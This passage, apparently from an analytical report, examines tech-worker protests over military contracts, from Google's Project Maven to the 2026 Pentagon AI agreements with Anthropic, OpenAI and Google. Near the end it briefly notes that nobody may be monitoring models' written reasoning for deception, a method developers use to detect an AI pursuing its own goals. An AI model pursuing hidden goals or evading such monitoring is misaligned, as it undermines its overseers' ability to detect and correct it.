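The president of the Alphabet Workers Union, which has no bargaining rights for most of its members, criticised Google for dropping the pledge without consulting employees. In London, the change started the DeepMind union drive and led to the petition that several hundred staff signed. Both were smaller than the Maven letter, and Google did not restore the pledge.

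By then, organising had become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that Google responded to the protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also blamed layoffs. The 2019 dismissals gave employees another reason for caution. Manson adds that many technology companies placed government work in separate units and let people who disliked it work elsewhere. This satisfied some objectors and probably left fewer people willing to campaign against the contracts.

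### What the protest changed at Google

Google's decision not to renew Maven is a fairly strong case of staff influence by the four questions for judging a protest. It came after the protest and met part of the main demand. The only other serious explanation is press exposure, and some of that came from staff. Google's withdrawal from JEDI is a weaker case, because its lack of a certification and the single-supplier rule might have been enough to keep it out.

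Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. It benefited employees who did not want to build targeting tools during those years, even though Google sold the military other services. But employees who wanted a permanent ban did not get one, because the company had kept the power to withdraw the pledge.

A year after dropping its ban on weapons work, Google was still examining such projects and sometimes leaving them. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The review may not have been the only reason.

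### What it changed at the Pentagon

The Pentagon continued Maven without cutting it back. It gave the programme another $100 million in April 2018, while Google employees were still signing the letter. Other companies then substituted for Google, so the protest did not stop the government from getting the work done.

The protest at Google may have delayed Maven. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike in which Maven played no part killed ten Afghan civilians. One member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would still be alive if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed, and he blamed the resistance at Google. But he had an interest in defending Maven, and nobody can know whether better software would have prevented the strike. Maven still spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest, and Palantir had its pilot within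 months. Any delay was probably longer for the map that Google had been expected to build than for the algorithms, which the Pentagon kept.

The Pentagon's ethics principles are a more plausible result of the protest. In February 2020 the department promised that its use of AI would be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had begun work on the principles in the summer of 2018, soon after Google's announcement. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the panel and was then still on Alphabet's board. Defense One reported in January 2019 that the principles were meant partly to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley.

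The timing and the stated purpose suggest that the protest contributed to the principles. Other causes are also possible, because the Pentagon had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012 and was expanding its use of AI quickly enough to need further rules. The principles also did not give the protesters what they had asked for. They concern how the military should develop and use AI, including in weapons, while the people who signed the Maven letter did not want Google to build such technology at all.

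## Microsoft, Amazon and the Israeli contracts

Less than nine months after Google gave in to its employees over Maven, Microsoft employees asked Microsoft to drop a military contract, and the company refused within days.

### The army headsets

In November 2018 the US Army chose Microsoft to adapt its HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for soldiers. The deal was worth $479 million and could cover up to 100,000 headsets. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft defends Pentagon HoloLens contract after employee pushback* (2019) quotes the military's statement that the headsets would "increase lethality" by helping soldiers detect and engage an enemy first.

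The employees published an open letter on 22 February 2019. According to Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019), they wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology, publish a policy committing to this, and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce the policy. More than 50 people signed at first, and Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’* reported over 250 signatures a few days later.

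Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told CNN that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that people had elected in democracies, an objection that more signatures would not have answered. *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (Tom's Hardware, 2019) reports that he said the issue was not what 100 people wanted but "being a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy".

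In October 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already written that employees who disliked a military project could ask to move to other work. The letter's signers replied that a transfer does not help people who don't know how the company will use what they build. Some engineers, for example, had developed HoloLens for purposes such as architecture and surgical training before the army contract existed.

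The programme grew in March 2021, when the army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. But soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and Congress cut funding to buy them. In February 2025 Microsoft announced that Anduril, a defence technology company, would take over development and production, while Microsoft supplied the cloud computing. The problems with the headsets explain this handover much better than the letter Nadella had rejected six years earlier. The army kept the programme, and Anduril had no objection to weapons work.

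### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract in April 2021, beating Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services* (2021). The two companies agreed to set up data centres in Israel and move the computing of ministries, public authorities and the armed forces to them. Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* put the cost of the data centres at about 4 billion shekels.

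In October 2021 Google and Amazon employees published an anonymous letter in *The Guardian* asking their employers to pull out of Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. They said that more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed internally. Both companies kept the contract, and Google fired more than 50 people after the sit-ins of April 2024.

Before the letter appeared, Google and Amazon had already given up much of their freedom to agree to it. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that their contracts would prevent them from shutting down services under boycott pressure. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* describes leaked ministry documents showing that the companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*,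 they also agreed to warn Israel, through signals hidden in payments, if they hand its data to a foreign court. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

Responding to criticism of Nimbus, a Google spokesperson said that the contract is for ministries that accept Google's terms of service, and that the work is "not directed at" classified or military computing relevant to weapons or intelligence. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services* quotes that statement and also reports that Israel requires two of its largest arms makers to use the service. Even if Google's terms forbid the uses that staff object to, the leaked contract removes the usual penalty for breaking them.

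In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* still described Google's and Amazon's agreements as hard to cancel, so the protests do not appear to have made them easier to leave. To satisfy the letter's signers, either company would have to break a current contract, whereas Google only had to let its Maven contract expire.

### From the staff campaign to the cut-off

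Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender and dealt with the Israeli defence ministry under its standard commercial terms, which banned using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had not promised to keep the service running if the ministry broke those terms.

The No Azure for Apartheid campaign began in May 2024, and Microsoft fired two of the campaign's organisers that October. In early 2025 the Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of AI models through Azure had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that more than a dozen employees then asked, in a forum for raising concerns with senior leaders, whether Microsoft was violating its human rights principles.

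On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) responded to concerns "from our employees and the public". It said it had reviewed documents and interviewed dozens of employees, with help from an outside firm, and had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Four days later Joe Lopez, a Microsoft engineer, interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. In July, 60 investors with $80 million in shares asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers for misuse of AI.

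On 6 August *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets published a much more specific allegation. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and *The Guardian* obtained internal Microsoft documents. These suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were in the Netherlands, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance, and the Israeli military denied that the company stored or processed its data.

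Nine days later Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate. Protesters set up camp on the Redmond campus the following week, and on 26 August a group occupied Smith's office. PC Gamer's *Protestors occupy Microsoft president's office* lists the four demands on the banner they hung: cut ties with Israel, call for an end to the "genocide and forced starvation", pay reparations to Palestinians, and end discrimination against workers. Microsoft fired four employees, including two who had joined the sit-in, over protests on its premises.

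On 25 September Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Investigators had found evidence that supported parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including records of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands. They had examined Microsoft's accounts, documents and messages, but not the customer's files.

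### What stopped and where the data went

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued to supply the ministry with software, other cloud services, translation tools and protection against cyberattacks. Smith did not name the unit, but Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, identified it as Unit 8200. They called the decision the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

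The recordings had probably left Microsoft's servers by then. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of *The Guardian*'s story, reports that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes. Unit 8200 apparently moved it out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and over a month before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so nobody has publicly confirmed the transfer to Amazon.

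Accounts differ on how Microsoft's decision affected Unit 8200. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that it was not harming military operations, though an Israeli official would have reason to say so whether or not it was true. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reported that there was no easy alternative and that a move could take months. According to +972 Magazine, before the unit used Azure it could store the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. It therefore needed another large cloud provider to keep the whole archive. If Amazon took the data, Microsoft's decision may have caused the unit some delay and expense without ending the surveillance.

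### Who can claim the credit

Supporters of the campaign called the decision a victory. Progressive International's *How Microsoft workers helped halt a major contract with the Israeli military* (2025) describes it as "a direct concession" to the petitions, disruptions and sit-ins. In a statement carried by TechYes, the organisers noted that the decision came less than a month after they occupied Smith's office.

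The dates do not support such a direct link. Microsoft announced the outside investigation before the encampment began and 11 days before the sit-in. The campaign's most visible result in its first year was a statement in which Microsoft cleared itself.

Smith credited *The Guardian*. He said its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get without breaching its promises of customer privacy. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) also attributes the decision to outside reporting and the legal review, not to staff criticism or whistleblowing. It adds that storing the data in Europe exposed Microsoft to EU law, which alarmed the company.

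The institute is wrong to dismiss whistleblowing, since the reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. Insiders' disclosures therefore contributed to the decision, even if open protest did not. But there is no public evidence that the leakers belonged to the campaign or shared its aims.

Microsoft has a reason not to credit sit-ins, since that would invite more of them, and the organisers have a reason to claim a victory, since it would help them recruit. Microsoft's actions are better evidence than either side's account. The company met none of the four demands on the banner in full, and it stopped only services connected with surveillance that reporters had exposed and that its own terms already prohibited.

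The press investigation was therefore probably the immediate cause. Staff pressure may have made the allegations harder for Microsoft to ignore. The company had cited employees' concerns when it announced its first review, and Smith addressed his September message to employees, saying that many of them cared about the subject. But Microsoft's lawyers and investors might have brought about the same decision on their own.

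Google also faced sit-ins and damaging leaks over its Israeli contract, but kept it. An important difference is that Microsoft could enforce its rules against the customer, while Google had apparently agreed not to. Employees elsewhere who want a result like the one at Microsoft may do better to look for evidence that a customer is breaking an existing rule than to ask the company to drop the customer. This would not help people who object to uses the rules allow.

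### Developments since the decision

In October 2025 Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) published a letter in which several rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. The campaign also continued inside the company. An organiser told The Nation (2025) that the internal petition had more than 2,100 signatures, roughly 1% of Microsoft's workforce, and that over 200 people had pledged to refuse technical support requests from the Israeli military. Refusing those requests would be an unprotected partial strike in the United States.

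In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders rejected a proposal that the company assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

In May 2026 Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, was leaving. Investigators from headquarters had examined whether the office had been open about the defence ministry's use of Azure. Several managers in its governance department also left, and Microsoft temporarily put the office under its French subsidiary. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, add that the inquiry had looked at conflicting loyalties among staff in Tel Aviv, some of whom supported the military after the October 2023 attacks. Employees' convictions can help a military customer as well as obstruct it. Some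 of the engineers who worked with Unit 8200 had also served in it, and one intelligence source told +972 Magazine that this had made the collaboration "much easier".

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 without reversing the cut-off. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises closer review of national-security work before the company signs a contract, and further checks when circumstances change. The company will also re-examine how it manages employees with foreign security clearances and give staff more guidance on acceptable use. Employees can already report suspected misuse anonymously through the Trusted Technology Review channel. The channel may help an employee who has evidence that a customer is breaking the rules, but it does not let her refuse an assignment.

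By May 2026, the Israeli military's computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, according to estimates reported by Globes. Microsoft was left with mainly simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue it on a smaller scale. This shift brings Microsoft closer to what the campaign asked for, but the work has gone to two companies that have apparently promised not to cut off the customer's service.

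The organisers protested at Microsoft's conference in San Francisco in June 2026, and in August they told KIRO 7 that the company still had to end its relationship with the Israeli military (*One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

### The cases compared

The table adds Google's Maven protest to the three disputes above. Where a company refused the demand, the fourth column gives another explanation for the refusal or for what happened later.

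| Protest | Demand | Company decision | Rival explanation | Duration | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Let the contract expire and adopted a narrower weapons pledge | Press exposure, partly through staff leaks | The pledge lasted until February 2025 | The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, possibly after a delay |
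| Microsoft, army headsets, 2019 | Cancel the contract, stop weapons work and appoint an outside ethics board | Refused | Technical trouble and funding cuts explain the later handover to Anduril | Microsoft ran the programme until 2025 | No visible effect from the protest; the programme continued under Anduril |
| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, from 2021 | Leave the contract and cut ties with the Israeli military | Refused | The contract limits the companies' power to withdraw | No concession to measure; the contract was still running in 2026 | No visible effect |
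| Microsoft, Azure, from 2024 | End the contracts with Israel and protect staff who speak out | Cut off some services to Unit 8200 in September 2025 | Press investigation, legal risk in Europe and investor pressure | Microsoft had not reversed the cut-off when it closed its inquiry in June 2026 | The unit reportedly moved its data first and planned to use Amazon; other military business with Microsoft continued |

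## The classified-network agreements of 2026

Microsoft rejected its employees' demand over the army headsets, and Google and Amazon rejected their employees' demands over Nimbus. In early 2026, Anthropic's management itself refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and the government responded by trying to shut the company out of federal work. Employees at Google and OpenAI then pressed their own companies to hold to similar limits.

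### The terms Anthropic would not accept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

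Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave mainly practical reasons. He told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Anthropic has no technical means of blocking uses of Claude that violate the two bans. It also cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it might never find out if a unit broke the terms.

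The Pentagon objected to the bans on principle. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He argued that the President and the American people decide what the armed forces do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. This is a serious argument, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Commanders also need to know that a supplier will not object halfway through an operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time whenever they wanted an exception to one of the bans.

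### The government's measures and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

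The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal letters dated 3 March followed. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never labeled an American company a supply chain risk before.

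Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Michael had described Anthropic as hostile in a memo of 2 March, but on 4 March he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

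Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic. She called his order a "secondary boycott", the labour-law term for the Boston dockers' refusal to unload Russian timber. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

The Pentagon has been winning the other case so far. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. The Pentagon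 may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

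The outcome matters to employees at other companies because it affects what their employers risk by agreeing with them. In 2018, Google risked losing the Maven contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon. A company that accepts a similar petition now also risks being excluded from defence supply chains by the government. Anthropic warned the D.C. Circuit that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

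### What part Anthropic's staff played

Anthropic refused as a company, and there is little sign that employees forced it to. Lin's account of the negotiations names Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, and describes no staff petition or threat to resign. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set up the company.

Staff may still have influenced the decision without organising. Anthropic recruited many of them by promising to develop AI safely, so Amodei had reason to expect resignations if he accepted the Pentagon's terms. He also took trouble to explain himself to staff, dismissing the safeguards in OpenAI's rival deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. But he wrote the memo after refusing the terms, so it is not evidence that employees pushed him to refuse.

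### Letters and a brief from rival companies' staff

Before the deadline passed, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to put aside their differences and join Anthropic in refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. By early March nearly 900 people had signed, about 800 of them from Google and the rest from OpenAI.

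The signers had identified the main weakness in each company's position, which was that the Pentagon could buy from another company if only one refused. If all the leading developers refused the same uses, the Pentagon would have to accept the limits or settle for a weaker model. The plan depended on every company refusing, but OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Executives could not simply have made a pact, because an agreement between competitors to refuse a customer can break antitrust law, although each company may decide separately to turn down the same terms.

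At Google, Alex Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in roughly a day on a petition to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. The petition sought protections similar to Anthropic's for Americans. Turner later regretted limiting it to Americans, because he thought the signers had conceded too much before any negotiation.

Employees also supported Anthropic in court. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, organised an *amicus* brief, which gives a court the views of people outside the case. In it, AI professionals who worked for Anthropic's competitors told the judges that its technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen of the signers came from Google DeepMind, and Turner says he was responsible for eight of them. Dean also signed, which made him the only Google executive to break publicly with the company's silence. Microsoft filed its own brief supporting Anthropic.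 Turner urged Google's lawyers to do the same, but Google did not.

The brief seems to have affected the Pentagon more than it affected Google. The *New York Times* reported on 18 March, in an article Turner quotes, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Project Maven after the 2018 protests. According to a former official, the employees' signatures added to the worry that Google might agree to a deal and then back out. Turner believes this slowed the negotiations.

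If he is right, staff can make their company a less attractive supplier even when its executives ignore them. But the company may then try to reassure a nervous customer by accepting looser limits, or by promising not to withdraw later, as Google had apparently done in the Nimbus contract.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI said its agreement of 27 February protected the principles Anthropic had defended. It published part of the contract the next day. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and both its main limits depended heavily on existing law and policy.

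The surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and only as consistent with a list of existing laws. Critics pointed out that US agencies can legally buy large amounts of personal data, such as location records, from commercial brokers. An agency that used AI to combine this data could learn a great deal about someone without breaking any law on the list.

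The weapons clause barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's policy on human judgment does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause added little to what the Pentagon already prohibited.

OpenAI argued that its deal was still safe because the contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its rules. It also said that the models would run in the cloud and not on weapons, that it would keep control of its safety systems, and that company staff with security clearances would stay involved. These arrangements could give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not monitor its models after delivering them. However, outsiders cannot check how well the arrangements work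 on a classified network.

On 2 March, after three days of criticism from users, lawyers and staff, Sam Altman announced new contract wording, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban explicitly included deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data, which closed most of the gap the critics had found. Altman also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a further change to the contract. He admitted that the rushed original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

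The word "intentionally" still allows accidental surveillance of Americans, and the clause on autonomous weapons did not change. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned that same month. She said the company should have deliberated more about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

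Turner published his account on 15 July 2026. His campaign began in January, after federal officers had shot two people dead, and first aimed to stop Google selling cloud services to immigration agencies. It soon widened to include the Pentagon deal. His account is partisan, and he names colleagues who he thinks let him down, but it describes how an employee without formal power tried to influence a decision by Google's leadership.

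He decided against the usual methods of protest because Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he expected its executives to be ready for sit-ins and strikes. He also judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because an AI company's progress depends heavily on a few people who are very hard to replace. He first thought he might need ten such people, then perhaps only Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project.

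Turner could point to a public pledge Dean had signed in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Dean would have to leave if Google accepted "all lawful uses", and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, would make large concessions to keep him. Turner chose not to rely on a group of senior people because Pichai could break it up by offering some members large retention bonuses.

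Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and brought a 25-page proposal. He had written it on holiday and improved it with help from specialists in military and surveillance law. It included contract terms against untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control. A seven-person review body, with two members from Google Cloud, would advise on contracts. Executives could overrule it but would have to disclose each such decision in a yearly report to all AI staff. Turner suggested that Dean run the body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

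Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal, but he expected it to and circulated a memo explaining why. On 1 April he wrote directly to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. They did not reply at first, and members of their teams eventually told him that an answer would take months.

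In late April more than 600 employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. Like the Maven letter, it asked the company to turn away a customer, but a much smaller share of employees signed it. Roughly 0.3% of the parent company's approximately 190,000 employees signed, compared with about 5% of Google's full-time staff for the Maven letter in 2018. The press reported the signed agreement on 27 April, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night.

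Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have produced at least one binding limit in the contract. That inference is not very strong, since Dean might have made the threat and failed, or Pichai might have decided that refusing the administration was riskier than losing him. Dean did leave in August to form a start-up with three other senior colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner says no public information connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon deal.

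### What Google agreed to

The Information reported that Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The BBC reported that the agreement also contains limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, and calls for appropriate human oversight and control. EconoTimes carries both reports.

Turner thinks the limits are weaker than these descriptions suggest. He says the contract states only that the military "should not" use the models in these ways, which creates no binding duty. He also considers the terms weaker than OpenAI's. His reading is plausible because contracts normally use "shall" or "must" for an obligation. The phrase could still influence officials who treat it as guidance, but Google would have difficulty suing over a breach.

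Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Hassabis argued internally that Google needs to work with democratic governments so that democratic values prevail. He also said the company's principles had not changed, although he had helped announce the end of its weapons pledge in 2025. According to Turner, the remaining test is whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

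That test can work when reviewers know what a project is for, as they did with the drone-swarm contest, and Turner accepts that review sometimes stops a contract. But when an agreement covers any lawful purpose, reviewers have no particular use to assess, and the Pentagon has no reason to tell them if it later uses Gemini to help choose a target.

Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would get access only through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model. With ordinary customers, this lets the supplier check requests for misuse. Turner guesses that Google installs its models on government servers with no connection to its own, since a commander would not send secret plans to a company data centre. In that case Google could not monitor anything. He adds that it may be that nobody is checking the models' written reasoning for signs of deception, which is one of the main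 ways developers detect an AI system pursuing its own goals.

### The people who resigned

Turner left after Google signed. He had already thought about leaving, and says he would probably have stayed a few more months without the deal. He had no other job lined up, and he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, announced in June that he was also leaving. He said management had "lost its moral compass" and, according to Collins (2026) in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, called the decision "unavoidable". When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of no one besides himself and Mayrhofer who had left over the agreement.

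More resignations followed in the autumn. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned in early October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for deploying AI safely and responsibly in military and classified settings. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC also spoke to several other people who had recently quit or were about to, but it gives no total.

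Sofia Liguori stopped working the day after the April deal, long before she resigned, using sick leave and holiday for what Biddle calls a "personal sick-out". In a farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would have a net positive effect on society. She also objected to helping build technology that makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". When she resigned, she made public the lifelong non-disparagement clause in her contract.

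Binding limits and independent review would have addressed much of what Turner and Kirsch complained about, but Liguori had come to doubt the whole race to build general-purpose AI. None of these four people is known to have left because of an assignment, so a right to decline military work would probably not have kept any of them.

Google has kept the agreement despite the resignations, which came when Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and several leading researchers had moved to competitors. Beatrice Nolan's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Fortune, 2026) reports that current and former employees named a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" as one of the things that had damaged confidence in the company. They also mentioned the delays and the earlier departures, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the Pentagon deal.

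### Judging the results

OpenAI's amendment is the clearest concession any of the companies made. It came within days of the criticism and tightened the limits on surveillance, one of the two subjects of the joint letter. Staff pressure is only one possible cause. Users were also deleting ChatGPT in protest, lawyers had publicly criticized the contract in detail, and Anthropic was gaining customers. The letter had only about 100 signatures from OpenAI, and it may have mattered less than the loss of users.

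Part of the concession may also no longer apply. In March, Altman described an exclusion for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May lists intelligence among the uses covered by its new agreements, including OpenAI's. The announcement does not prove that those agencies now use OpenAI's models.

Google gave its objectors less, signing the contract that the April letter asked it to refuse. The "should not" wording is the only visible sign that anyone considered their concerns, and Google could equally have included it to match its rivals or limit bad publicity. Google's agreement came two months after OpenAI's. The staff campaign may have delayed it, but other parts of a complicated negotiation could also explain the gap.

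Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon then had to replace a model it valued. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete, some seven months after Trump's order. However, the government did not entirely stop using Anthropic's technology. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the company's Mythos model.

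The Pentagon got most of what it wanted. It rejected Anthropic's conditions, found other suppliers and made lawful use central to its agreements with eight companies. OpenAI's amended clause is the main publicly known exception, but the Pentagon can give work that OpenAI refuses to a supplier with looser terms. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway.

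### Whether many suppliers weakened the staff

Employees had less leverage because the military had several willing suppliers. Any one company's refusal had less practical effect, which gave executives an easy answer to a petition. They could say that the military would use AI regardless, so the company might as well have some influence and the revenue. Threats to leave for a rival were also less credible, since most rivals had accepted much the same terms.

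The number of suppliers only partly explains why the campaigns achieved so little. Google also had rivals willing to work for the Pentagon in 2018, yet it gave up Maven. By 2026 the contracts were worth more, Google had dropped its weapons pledge, and the government had shown what it might do to a company that refused. Google employees had also seen colleagues lose their jobs after the 2024 sit-ins, which may be one reason so few signed the April letter.

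The suppliers are also not perfect substitutes for one another. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael kept negotiating after the formal designation, which suggests that both thought Claude would be hard to replace. A company whose model is well ahead can insist on conditions while its lead lasts, and the few researchers responsible for that lead have more influence over the company than several hundred signatories do. Turner understood this when he went to Dean, but he could not make Dean use that influence.
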